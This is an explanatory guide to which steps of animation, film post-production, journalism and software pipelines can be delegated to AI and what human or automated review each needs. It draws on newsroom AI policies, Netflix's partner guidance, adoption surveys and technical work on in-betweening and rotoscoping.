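# Which creative-production tasks to delegate to AI, and what review each one needs

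## The four pipelines and their terms

Delegating creative production to AI means having an AI system do part of the work of making a film, news story or computer program that a person would otherwise do. The tasks follow an order. For example, an artist draws a storyboard from a finished script, and a reporter quotes from an interview after someone has transcribed it. Studios and software teams call this series of tasks a *pipeline*, and each task in it is a *step*. Some steps end at a *review gate*, where work stops until a person or an automated check accepts it. *Release* is when the audience or users receive the work, through publication, broadcast, streaming or deployment. Animation, film post-production, journalism and software all had review gates long before AI, and AI steps now have to fit around them.

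### Animation

*Generative AI for Cel-Animation* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of work in cel animation, which is drawn by hand. Directors, writers and producers settle the script. Designers draw the characters, props and places for later artists to copy, and the director and storyboard artists turn the script into a sequence of panels that fixes composition, acting and timing. Layout artists then set the framing and perspective of each shot. Key animators sketch the main poses, and a second round of key drawing refines them. Assistant animators draw the in-betweens, the frames that carry a movement from one key pose to the next. Colourists fill the drawings from fixed colour models, and compositors combine characters, backgrounds and effects into finished shots, matching light and shadow. Clean-up, which turns rough sketches into polished lines, usually happens during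 the second round of key drawing, though some studios do it after the in-betweens.

The director's approval of the storyboard is the first hard gate, because all later work is based on the storyboard. Animation directors correct the key drawings before the second round. Inspectors check the work again at several later points, and Tang and colleagues count these checks among the time-consuming parts of the job. The director accepts the finished shots or sends them back, and a producer approves the complete work for the broadcaster or streaming service that ordered it.

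### Film post-production

Post-production starts when shooting ends. An editor assembles the footage, and the director and producers approve a final cut. Crews call this approval picture lock. Effects artists, sound editors and the composer time their work to the locked cut, so a later change of a few frames can force all of them to redo work.

Rotoscoping comes next for many effects shots. Duke University describes it as tracing elements of live-action footage to use as a base for computer-generated images. Tracing an actor's outline frame by frame lets an artist put an explosion behind him. Rotoscoping is one of the oldest uses of AI in the trade. *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, released in March 2022, used Runway's software to automate it. Effects artists build on the traced shots, and an effects supervisor reviews their versions as they come in. Sound editors and mixers clean the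 dialogue and balance it with effects and music. A colourist grades the picture, adjusting colour and brightness so that neighbouring shots match.

The director usually approves the mix and, often with the cinematographer, the grade. Technical quality control comes last. Technicians compare the finished file with the distributor's specification, looking for dropped frames, wrong loudness or late subtitles. The producer or studio signs off the film, but a distributor can still refuse the file.

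### Journalism

A reporter gathers material from interviews, documents and visits, transcribes the recordings and writes a draft. The desk editor who assigned the story reads it, questions the reporter and asks for changes. The copy desk then checks names, figures, grammar and house style and often writes the headline. Lawyers read stories that could lead to a legal claim. A duty editor publishes the story, and the editor-in-chief is responsible for the result. In small newsrooms one person does several of these jobs, so two formally separate reviews may be the same editor reading the story twice. The whole process can take less than an hour.

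### Software

A team begins with a specification, a statement of what the program should do. A developer writes the code, and the same developer or a colleague writes tests, small programs that run the code and check that its results are correct. The developer then opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change for others to review before the team merges it into the project. Tests run automatically on the pull request, and another developer reads it. The team merges the change and deploys it to the servers that users reach only after it passes both gates, the tests and the review. The reviewer approves the change, and the owner of the service or a release manager typically approves the deployment. Software is the only one of the four pipelines in which automated checks already covered most of the work before generative AI. A team can often withdraw a bad release within minutes.

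### The terms, on one example

Suppose a newspaper is preparing a story about a bridge that will close for fifteen weeks. A reporter records an interview with the city engineer, a developer builds a small map of detours for the web page, and an animator makes a ten-second clip of the repair. Transcribing the interview is one step, and giving that step to speech software is *delegation*.

The *success rate*, q, is the probability that one AI attempt at a step gives acceptable output. If software returns a usable transcript for 95 of every 100 interviews, q = 0.95. The *catch rate*, d, is the share of faulty drafts that a review stops. An editor who stops 8 of every 10 has d = 0.8. An *escaped error* is one that passes every review gate and reaches readers. For example, the software might print "fifty weeks" where the engineer said "fifteen", and the editor might miss it before the page goes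 live.

*Checking cost* is the human time needed to instruct the AI and judge one output, so counting only the time spent reading the output understates it. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with AI coding agents, which plan changes, run commands and edit files by themselves. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers found seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent what went wrong, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions. The sample was small and each coding task was limited to about forty minutes, so the list is a better guide to what supervision involves than to how long each stage takes.

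*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The desk editor shows it by passing the bridge story because the draft reads smoothly. Loss of skill is a separate danger that can look the same from outside. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) warn of developers who keep approving work they can no longer judge.

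*Correlated errors* are errors that both the maker and the checker are likely to miss because they share a model, a source or an assumption. If the newspaper asks a second AI system to check the draft against the transcript, it will find "fifty" in both places and report a match. The same thing can happen with the map if one model writes both the code and the tests from the same misreading of the closure dates.

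### Manual, augmented and automated steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides steps by who does the work and whether a person checks the result. A person does a *manual* step without AI. In an *augmented* step, AI produces the output and a person verifies it. In an *automated* step, AI produces the output and no person verifies it before the next step begins.

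In their example, a data scientist defines a business question and later presents the findings, both by hand. In between, AI fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts a report, and the data scientist checks only the report. Drafting the report is an augmented step, while fetching and analysis are automated. Together, the three form an *AI chain*, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the output of the last.

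Whether a step is augmented or automated depends on whether a person checked that step's own output, not on the quality of the AI. In the bridge story, transcription is augmented if the reporter replays the tape against the software's transcript. But if software transcribes the tape, another program picks out the quotations and drafts the story, and the editor reads the draft, transcription is automated, however carefully the editor reads, because nobody has compared the transcript with the tape.

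If only an automated test checks the map code, the step counts as automated with a machine gate after it, because no person has verified the code. If a reporter writes a draft and has AI rewrite the opening paragraph, that counts as two steps, one manual and one delegated.

A chain succeeds only if every step does. Demirer and colleagues assume that steps fail independently, so the chain's success rate is the product of the steps' rates. If transcription has a success rate of 0.95, and choosing quotations and drafting have rates of 0.9 each (all invented figures), the chain produces a sound draft about 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77). In their model, the worker repeats the attempt until the output is right. This assumes that the checker can always tell whether the output is right, which means a catch rate of 1. With the editor's catch rate (d) of 0.8, about 5 in 100 first drafts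 would be faulty but accepted (0.23 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05).

In their model, a person always verifies the last output of a chain, so only the earlier steps can be automated. A real pipeline could automate the final step too. For example, a newspaper could have software translate its stories and post them without anyone reading the result.

Chains of consecutive AI steps are already common. Demirer and colleagues found them far more often than chance would produce, both in business processes written down by practitioners and in lists of occupational tasks. The practitioners' processes are the stronger evidence, because a language model put the occupational tasks in order.

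### Five kinds of error

Errors differ in what a checker must have in hand to see them. The bridge story can go wrong in five ways.

| Kind of error | In the bridge story | What the checker must compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The story gives the closure as fifty weeks | The recording, or the city's notice |
| Functional (the code does the wrong thing) | The map sends drivers onto the closed bridge | A test with a known right answer, or the specification |
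| Visual or continuity | The bridge has three arches in one shot and four in the next | The neighbouring shots and the design drawings |
| Rights and consent | The page carries a photograph licensed for print only | The licence, contract or release form |
| Disclosure | A synthetic voice reads the story aloud and no label tells listeners so | The record of how staff made the piece, and the outlet's rule on labels |

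Tang and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often contain irrelevant items or nonsensical text. Anyone looking at the picture can spot these errors, but a scar that moves from one cheek to the other shows up only when someone compares two shots side by side. Factual errors are even harder to spot, because a wrong number looks the same as a correct one.

Rights errors can't be seen in the work itself, and sometimes there is no settled document to check it against. According to Cartoon Brew, a trade site, nearly half of the generative-AI users surveyed for a 2025 report by the research firm Luminate admitted using the tools to mimic particular creators or studios. Disney and Universal have sued the image-generation company Midjourney. Massey University's *Generative AI in the creative sector* reports uncertainty among New Zealand creators over who owns what the tools produce. Some of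 them kept generative AI out of projects centred on Te Ao Māori, the Māori world, because they feared misrepresentation and loss of control over cultural data. Such projects depend on the consent of a community, and a signed release form may not be enough to establish it.

Reviewers need production records to catch disclosure errors. Lang (2026) reported in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* that the documentary series *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", a figure Netflix's co-chief executive gave on an earnings call. A reviewer who had only the finished episodes would have trouble identifying those minutes.

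### How widely the four industries use AI

Software has the best figures. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by the training company Ardan Labs, gives 83% for 2026. The last rise is uncertain. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the question changed in 2026 and that people choose to take part, so they are not a random sample.

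Developers use AI much less as work nears release. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Most of this delegation seems to be augmented. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of 1,100 people in late April, found that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Trust is also lower for important work. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents chose "when I can easily verify the output" to describe how far they trust AI output, and under 7% extended their trust to important work decisions.

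The clearest figure for film comes from one company, Netflix. Lang reported that it had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles in the first half of 2026, mostly in post-production, for work such as larger crowds, historical battles and establishing shots. That count includes any title in which AI was used, even for a single shot. Adoption looks more limited elsewhere. The Russian trade outlet Sostav reported in *Только 17% крупных кино- и игровых студий используют ИИ в производстве* (2026) that 17% of large film and game studios were using AI in production, with legal and control risks as the main obstacle.

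Netflix named no animated production among its 300. In China, more than 70% of leading animation and online-game companies have AI production pipelines in place, according to an industry report covered by the journalist 徐 (2026) in *超七成动漫头部企业落地AI流水线*. That figure covers only leading firms and combines animation with games. *D5.5 Stakeholders' needs and impact of new technologies on EAIE value chain* (Vlassis, 2026) drew on 446 survey responses and found that European animation professionals tended to see generative AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, with intellectual property a leading concern. These attitudes may be a poor guide to what studios do.

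Individual journalists have adopted AI faster than their newsrooms. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by the media-software company Cision. Only a fifth said they do not use AI, down from a third a year earlier. In a survey of British journalists by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 60% reported some integration of AI in their newsroom, and most described it as limited. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) covers newsrooms in 86 countries and reports that 52% of respondents named cultural resistance or scepticism as the biggest barrier to using AI. When reporters use AI on their own initiative, an editor may not know which steps of a story they delegated.

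### Three views and four questions

People who run these pipelines tend to hold one of three views. Some would keep AI out of the finished work and allow it, at most, in research and sketches; Netflix's guidelines for its production partners similarly distinguish temporary from final material. Others would delegate mechanical steps, such as transcription or in-betweening, and keep the creative ones for people. A third group would delegate any step that is easy to check, whatever kind of step it is, weighing the effort of checking and the AI's success rate against the time the step takes by hand.

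The views lead to different choices for the bridge story. Someone who wants no AI in the finished work would accept a machine transcript as a working note but would not print a machine-written sentence. Someone who delegates mechanical steps would have AI produce the transcript and the clip's in-between frames, but would write the draft themselves. Someone who delegates whatever is easy to check might give AI the whole map, because a few tests will show whether the detours work, but hesitate over the transcript if checking it means replaying the entire tape.

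The four pipelines differ in whether errors stay in the step where they are made or carry into later steps, whether human reviewers catch those errors, whether tests and AI reviewers can do the checking instead, and where in the pipeline the reviews should take place.

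## First view: keep AI out of the finished work

In the first view, AI may sort documents, find reference images or produce a rough version for the team to discuss, but people make the words and pictures that the audience receives. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, announced in October 2026 that it had put a rule of this kind in its union contract. Its article *Why We're Banning AI* commits the magazine to "remaining handmade". The word "banning" overstates the rule, since Werdmuller (2026) explains in *Current Affairs says it's banning AI* that staff can use AI for other parts of the job as long as they write and illustrate the published pieces themselves.

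The permitted work can be substantial. The Financial Times forbids AI in the writing process, yet it used AI to sort 10,800 complaints from Tesla customers, according to Digiday's *From fringe to frontline*. Its reporters then wrote a story about job cuts among the officials who assess the risks of self-driving cars. The Los Angeles Times accepts AI for research and reporting in opinion pieces by outside contributors, known as op-eds, but does not accept generated text. That rule comes from a survey by Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, who contacted opinion editors at 24 American newspapers. None of those who replied would take AI-written op-eds, as Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, reports. (The site that ran this summary drafts such posts with AI and has an editor revise them, which the Los Angeles Times would not allow in its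 own op-eds.)

### Why people hold this view

One reason is that the person named on a story is accountable for every word of it, which is hard when they didn't choose the words. Alex Preston, a freelance critic, ran his own draft of a book review through an AI tool before sending it to the New York Times. The tool added material from a Guardian review of the same book, which Preston failed to notice and remove. The Times ended its relationship with him, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*. Because Preston had written a draft himself, he would have complied with a rule that required only a human first draft.

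Editors also worry about trust. Mills and Russo (2026), in *The American Conservative's AI Writing Policy*, present the policy as a way to keep the trust their magazine has built with readers over a quarter of a century. Nathan Robinson of Current Affairs objects to giving readers something that looks like a person's thoughts but is the product of "disembodied mathematical formulas". Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor in Toronto, exposed a freelancer whose work he believed was machine-made. He admitted that one of her published essays was impressive, but told readers "it has no value to me if it's not created by a person". Improving the models would not remove that objection, because it is not about mistakes.

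Some evidence supports the argument from mistakes. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, to check 186,000 articles published by about 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025. They classed about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, and found these articles 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain hallucinated (made-up) claims. AI text was more common in small local papers, though, so lighter editing there may account for part of the gap. Models have also improved since then.

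Robinson's other reason is that technology should help workers, not replace them. Studios also have a legal reason. If a designer uses a generated picture only to explain the mood of a scene, the audience never sees it, so the studio has less to fear from an artist who recognises their own style in it. The studio still has to worry about what the designer uploaded to make the picture.

Finally, the rule is easy to state. Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans. Period." A contributor can follow this rule without estimating how often an AI succeeds or how long its output takes to check.

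### Netflix's guidance for production partners

Netflix also starts by keeping AI out of the finished work, but it lets partners ask for exceptions. In July 2025 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, disclosed that the Argentine science-fiction series *The Eternaut* contained the first AI-generated final footage in a Netflix original. The company published guidance for its production partners the next month. They must disclose every use of generative AI, but only some uses need legal approval, according to Kidscreen's *Netflix publishes a policy for GenAI in content production* (2025). TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* adds that the principles cover "partner vendors", so they may also apply to an effects house that a producer hires.

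A partner compares each planned use with five principles, which TVBEurope sets out:

1. The output does not copy identifiable features of material the production does not own, or infringe copyright.
2. The tool does not store, reuse or train on the production's data, including what the tool produces.
3. Where possible, staff use the tool in an enterprise-secured environment, a protected business system that safeguards what they put in.
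4. The generated material is temporary and does not form part of the final deliverables, the files the partner hands over.
5. Nobody uses generative AI to replace performers, create new performances or do union-covered work without consent.

The fourth principle is the first view almost word for word. The others would matter even if the finished work contained no generated frames. An artist who uploads an unreleased script to a public chatbot to get costume ideas could break the second principle, even if the costumes in the film are hand-drawn.

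If the partner can confirm all five principles, the use can generally go ahead once Netflix knows about it. If the partner answers "no" or "unsure" to any of them, it must ask its Netflix contact first and may need written approval. Including "unsure" matters most for the second principle, because a small effects company may not know what a software supplier does with uploaded footage.

According to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*, Netflix's partners always need written approval in advance for AI changes to a character or performance, any generative AI in the final product, and uses that materially affect union work. Netflix also tells partners to avoid fabricated content that viewers could mistake for real events, and it forbids them to let models train on material destined for Netflix. The guidelines generally allow partners to use AI for ideas.

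Under Netflix's rules, a production designer can generate mood images for a meeting after telling Netflix. A supervisor who wants a generated crowd in a finished shot needs written approval, and one who wants to alter an actor's performance needs approval and the actor's consent. These graded requirements explain how Netflix could have a principle against generated final material and still use generative AI on hundreds of titles.

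The financial incentive to grant approval is strong. Fortune (2026) reported that Netflix made the AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* twice as fast and at half the cost, in a year when it may spend up to $20 billion on content. If approval for final footage becomes routine, the fourth principle will be more of a duty to notify than a limit. The caution about real events will be hardest to apply in documentaries, whose viewers expect to see things that happened.

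The principles seem unchanged since 2025. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted the same wording that November, and ContentGrip's *Netflix sets AI guardrails for content production partners* describes the same limits on copyright, data and consent.

Netflix's approval comes before the AI step, when there is no output to review, so the approver considers the tool, the licences and the consents. That works for catching rights and consent errors, but someone still has to check the finished shots for visual errors.

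### Consent from performers and unions

Netflix wrote its fifth principle two years after Hollywood's actors and writers went on strike. The two unions shut down film and television production for four months in 2023, in a dispute partly over protections against AI, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*.

The contract that ended the actors' strike covers *digital replicas*, computer-made versions of a performer's voice or likeness. A producer needs the performer's consent to make one and must give a reasonably specific description of how the production will use it. Using the replica in a different film requires separate consent. The contract also covers *synthetic performers*, artificial characters that audiences would not recognise as any real actor. No performer can give consent for these, so the producer must notify the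 union and give it a chance to bargain.

The Writers Guild's 2023 contract gives more weight to the writer's choice. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell the writer if any material it provides came from AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees. These terms protect writers' credit and pay but don't keep AI-written dialogue off the screen, so they don't go as far as the first view. Both 2023 contracts ran to mid-2026, so a production starting now should check the terms that have replaced them.

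Netflix operates in 190 countries, many of which these agreements don't cover. The part of its fifth principle about performances can protect an actor in any of them, but the part about union-covered work helps only where a union has a contract.

The union contract at Current Affairs binds the employer as well as the staff, so the magazine can't respond to a bad year by replacing its illustrators with generated pictures unless the union agrees to change the contract. Werdmuller also sees a benefit for readers, because the magazine can't publish in high volume and has to compete on quality.

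### Where writing begins

Newsrooms that ban AI from writing have to decide what counts as writing, and three disputes in 2026 produced three different answers.

In August the Financial Times published a column on American tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist. Days later it disclosed in a note that AI had condensed a longer draft before the newspaper received it, and that its editorial code prohibits AI "in the writing process". Drezner (2026), in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, points out that the column drew on more than twenty years of Hausmann's work. Nobody could seriously doubt whose argument it was. Drezner calls the breach a clear ethical foul but thinks its scope is less clear, and he quotes Ren LaForme of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school: "When does an editing tool become a writing tool?"

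Whoever condenses a text decides what to leave out. Hausmann's column describes a tariff on certain imports as a tax on American companies' foreign earnings "to a first approximation". An AI tool told to save space may well cut those four words, and the sentence would then claim more than he meant. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, questions whether it makes sense to forbid writers to condense their own text with AI. He would let a writer cut for space without disclosure but require disclosure when the cuts alter the substance. The distinction is sensible, but the writer has to compare the two versions to know which kind of cut the tool made.

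Cath Ellis, who is responsible for quality and integrity at Western Sydney University in Australia, wrote an opinion piece urging students to do their own work. She was replying to another academic's complaint that students relied on chatbots to write essays. The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age removed her piece after reporting showed that she had prepared it with Microsoft's Copilot without telling the newspapers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1512* records her explanation that she used Copilot to structure her own notes. According to a Guardian report copied in AInauten's *Sydney academic used AI to write SMH opinion piece*, the university called her use "appropriate" and the Herald called the piece "unacceptable".

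Alan Finkel, Australia's former chief scientist, describes the same article as written by AI. His main complaint in *Writing is an exercise in the art of persuasion* is that every reader deserves to know whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Both descriptions could be accurate. If Copilot turned notes into paragraphs, Ellis supplied the ideas and the machine supplied much of the prose.

Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, used AI the most and faced the fewest consequences. He told the news outlet NOTUS that he writes everything with AI for the same reason he uses a calculator for math. Paul Gigot, who runs the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages, defended Druckenmiller's column there attacking the US Treasury secretary's intervention in the bond market. Gigot's test is whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing and credibility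 to make it. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the Journal added no disclosure even after Druckenmiller confirmed he had used AI. The newsroom has separate standards, which require a journalist to review any work with AI inputs before publication. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some newsroom staff and the Journal's union raised concerns about the precedent, while Gigot dismissed critics as "media hall monitors".

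Gigot could apply his test because he had known Druckenmiller for years, but an editor can't apply it to a stranger. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column in April 2026 and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match the name on the article.

In May 2026, the New York Times told freelancers not to use generative AI "to create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing, according to *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026). The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software", which, read literally, would rule out a word processor's spelling checker. USA Today allows basic spelling and grammar checks but no other AI assistance.

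The table applies three of these rules to the three disputes and to a fourth, in which Jo Tarnawsky, a contributor to the Australian news site Crikey, said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes find better phrasings. The verdicts follow from the wording of each rule, and only the Journal's verdict on Druckenmiller is a decision the paper made.

| Author and use of AI | New York Times: no drafting, editing or rephrasing with AI | Los Angeles Times: research allowed, no generated text | Journal opinion pages: the author's own argument |
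|---|---|---|---|
| Hausmann: condensed his own draft | Breaks the rule | Unclear, because a shortened text may or may not count as generated | Passes |
| Ellis: structured her own notes, by her account | Breaks the rule | Depends on whether Copilot's wording stayed in | Probably passes |
| Druckenmiller: wrote the column with AI | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Passed |
| Tarnawsky: proofreading and some phrasing | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule only where she kept generated phrasing | Probably passes |

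The New York Times's list gives the clearest answers, but it treats a writer who proofreads with AI like one who has AI write the whole piece. All four pass the Journal's test, and readers learn nothing from it about how the authors made their articles. The Los Angeles Times's rule comes closest to the purpose of the first view, but an editor would find it the hardest to apply because the answer depends on which of the AI's words remain in the finished piece.

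The punishments did not match the amount of AI used either. Hausmann's article got a note, Ellis's was taken down, and Druckenmiller's stayed up without comment. Crikey took down four of Tarnawsky's articles, but The Saturday Paper kept one of hers online and added a note about her limited use of ChatGPT.

### Objections and replies

Editors often can't tell whether a contributor has followed the rule. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, used the AI detector Pangram to check 310 guest pieces from one month of the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal. Pangram labelled 10 as AI-written, meaning it attributed at least 80% of the text to AI, and 40 more as partly AI-written. Of these 50 pieces, 29 ran in papers that prohibit such writing (12 in the Times and 17 in the Post) and 21 in the Journal. These counts don't show whether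 a ban lowers the rate, because the three papers may have published very different numbers of guest pieces.

Pangram's maker gives its false-positive rate as 0.01%. At that rate the program would wrongly flag about 0.03 pieces in 310, and even a rate a hundred times higher would produce only about three false flags. Most of the 50 therefore probably contain some machine-written text. But a flag does not establish what the author did. Santiago Schnell, a university provost whose Post column scored 100%, replied that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check grammar. He also noted evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him.

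Pangram attributed over 70% of psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert's November 2026 essay in the New York Times to AI, and it classified an essay he wrote for the paper in 2012 as entirely human. Alpert denies using AI at all. Dupré found the contrast between the essays striking, but an editor who wanted to act on it would have only Pangram's scores and Alpert's denial to go on. Alpert asked whether writers must now document their writing process to defend themselves.

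Newspaper editors have reached similar conclusions. Megan Schrader of the Denver Post screens submissions with a detector but is certain the paper has still unknowingly published AI-written material. Helen Jung of the Oregonian has tested detectors and does not find them especially reliable. Film studios have a comparable problem with their suppliers. Mark Lezama, a copyright lawyer quoted by his firm, Knobbe Martens, thinks Netflix's guidance can reduce the company's legal and reputational risk, but that its success depends on whether partners comply.

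Supporters can reply that rules against inventing quotations have always depended on honesty too, and no newspaper has dropped them because some reporters cheat. A stated rule gives an editor grounds to remove a piece and tells honest contributors what to do. But the rule only works if contributors have read it. Crikey's editor, Sophie Black, admitted that the site had not sent Tarnawsky its guidelines before she submitted her article. Albergotti's figures also show no sign of AI in 260 of the 310 pieces. He attributes this mostly to the poor quality of machine prose and slightly to fear of embarrassment. If he is right, more contributors will use AI as its prose improves.

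Enforcement should be easier with staff, whose drafts an editor can ask to see. It looks weakest with outside contributors. Russell and colleagues found that opinion pieces in the same three national papers were 6.4 times more likely than their news articles to contain AI-generated content, and many of the flagged authors were prominent public figures. Editors can't currently rely on voluntary disclosure either, since only five of the 100 flagged newspaper articles the researchers examined by hand disclosed any AI use.

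A second objection is that the rule treats help from AI and help from people inconsistently. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, notes that prominent people published op-eds written entirely by their staff long before AI, with little controversy. Jung also thinks it would be hard to stop ordinary contributors from polishing their prose with AI when newspapers already print columns that communications staff wrote for executives. Tofel would settle this by disclosing both ghostwriters and AI, although he treats op-eds as a special case and thinks the Journal was mostly right. A defender of the first view could also answer that an editor can question a human ghostwriter about a claim and hold that person responsible for it. That supports a ban on AI text but doesn't justify hiding the ghostwriter.

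The strongest practical objection is that errors can enter through the uses the rule permits. AI research led to mistakes in articles published by the technology site Ars Technica and the Danish newspaper Berlingske. In the bridge story, a reporter who trusts a machine transcript could type "fifty weeks" into the article themselves. The article would satisfy the Los Angeles Times's rule and still be wrong. Supporters can fairly reply that the rule keeps out the errors an AI makes while drafting, and that reporters have always had to check their notes. But nobody listened to the recording to make this transcript, so someone has to listen to it to check the transcript.

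## Second view: delegate the mechanical steps

People who hold the second view would give AI repetitive work that has a right answer, such as transcribing a recording. In a film, they would delegate such steps even when the audience sees the output, but leave the story, the acting, the design and the final approval to humans.

Sixte de Vauplane, co-founder of the French children's animation company Animaj, told Cartoon Brew that his tools should remove the "tedious, time-consuming parts" of an animator's job so that animators can try more versions of a scene. Luminate's *Animation + AI* (2025), which the trade site also summarised, describes a "middle path" where software takes over repetitive steps such as colouring and in-betweening.

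Software companies seem to be building for this division of work. Roland Berger's *AI in VFX* (2026) used an AI agent to compare 313 documented product features with 82 steps in visual-effects work. The features clustered in rotoscoping, clean-up, noise removal and similar steps, where the task is clear and a checker can compare the result with a known reference. Far fewer covered supervision, art direction or continuity between shots. The features came mainly from vendors' documentation, so they show what companies offer, not how well it works.

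### In-betweening

In 3D animation, a character is a digital puppet with many controls. An animator sets the controls for each key pose, and the software fills in the frames between them, usually with a smooth curve. Smooth motion looks wrong for a character like Pocoyo, Animaj's preschool hero, who holds a pose and then snaps into the next. If he moves smoothly, de Vauplane says, "he's not Pocoyo anymore".

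Animaj's researchers trained a model on 8.5 hours of finished animation of a single character. Raël, Boucher and Lhermitte (2026), in *Adaptive Interpolation-Synthesis for Motion In-Betweening on Keyframe-Based Animation*, describe each pose with 596 numbers, and the model makes two guesses for each number in each frame. One guess is a mixture of the key poses on either side:

interpolated value = (1 − α) × previous key pose + α × next key pose

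The model chooses α, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each frame. It can keep α near 0 for several frames and then jump to 1, which produces the snap. The other guess is a value that the model predicts directly, and this one can lie outside the range of the two key poses. A weight β, also between 0 and 1, combines them:

final value = (1 − β) × interpolated value + β × predicted value

Suppose a hand is 10 cm above a table in one key pose and 30 cm above it in the next. With α = 0.25, the interpolated height is 15 cm. An animator might want the hand to dip before it rises, which is called anticipation, but interpolation can't go below 10 cm. If the model predicts 6 cm and sets β = 0.8, the final height is 7.8 cm (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6), so the hand dips.

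The researchers also tested each kind of guess alone. Direct prediction made simple movements jitter and drifted away from the animators' key poses. Interpolation handled anticipation poorly. On five minutes of production material, the error score was 32.70 for direct prediction, 1.86 for interpolation and 1.77 for the combination. Most of the accuracy therefore came from staying close to the animators' key poses.

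The model makes mistakes when it lacks key poses. Raël and colleagues trained versions on randomly chosen poses, which often left out the ones that marked a sudden movement. Those versions could not time the movement correctly, so they produced a gradual slide and sometimes added movements that nobody had asked for. Choosing training poses at moments when the character slows down reduced both problems. The final model can still fail if an animator places key poses in a different pattern, and it can't fill long gaps. In production the gaps average five to ten frames, less than half a second. An animator who sets too few key poses leaves some of the acting to the model.

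Hand-drawn in-betweens add another difficulty, because a drawing has no controls for software to read. The software has to match each line in one drawing with its counterpart in the next, and a line can vanish when an arm passes in front of the body. *Sketch Animation* (2025), a survey, covers several methods for matching lines and handling hidden parts. Turning a character round is harder still, and methods that interpolate lines do poorly on it, according to *Workflow-friendly Anime In-betweening Using Video Generation Models* (2026). Video-generation models handle turns better because they have learned how things move, but their output needs further work to meet the technical standards of anime production.

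### Rotoscoping

To cut an actor out of a shot, an artist makes a *matte*, an image that records how much of each pixel belongs to the actor. A pixel on the edge of the hair might be 40% hair and 60% wall, so its value is 0.4. To put an explosion behind the actor, software fills that pixel with a mix of 40% hair colour and 60% explosion colour. If the matte has a 1 there instead, some of the old wall's colour stays in the new shot, and if it has a 0, the strand disappears.

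AI can estimate these values in every frame. Roland Berger reports that CopyCat, a tool in the compositing program Nuke, learns from frames an artist has finished and applies the result to the rest of the sequence.

Hair causes many of the failures. *MatAnyone 2* (2025) compares its model with two others on real footage. One of the others produced blurry mattes around hair, and the other produced hard, cutout-like edges. The new model handled wind-blown hair and difficult light better, but its developers judged the results themselves. Models can also mistake part of the background for the figure.

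Better filming doesn't remove the problem. *Capture Stage Matting* (2025) explains that a longer exposure reduces the noise that causes model errors but blurs a moving person, and that even in a purpose-built studio the lighting can make fine hair disappear from the matte. Beards are a special case because skin and hair have no clear boundary. *Wispy to Voluminous* (2026), which reconstructs facial hair strand by strand, used AI-generated mattes only after manual cleanup in Photoshop.

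### Generated backgrounds and effects shots

A text prompt gives a director little control over a generated shot, so productions usually supply pictures too. Google's *Behind “ANCESTRA”* describes how the team made footage of a baby in the womb for director Eliza McNitt's short film *Ancestra*. They fine-tuned an image model, training it further on a small set of reference pictures, and used a chatbot to refine the prompts. The image model produced stills, and a video model turned those into moving scenes.

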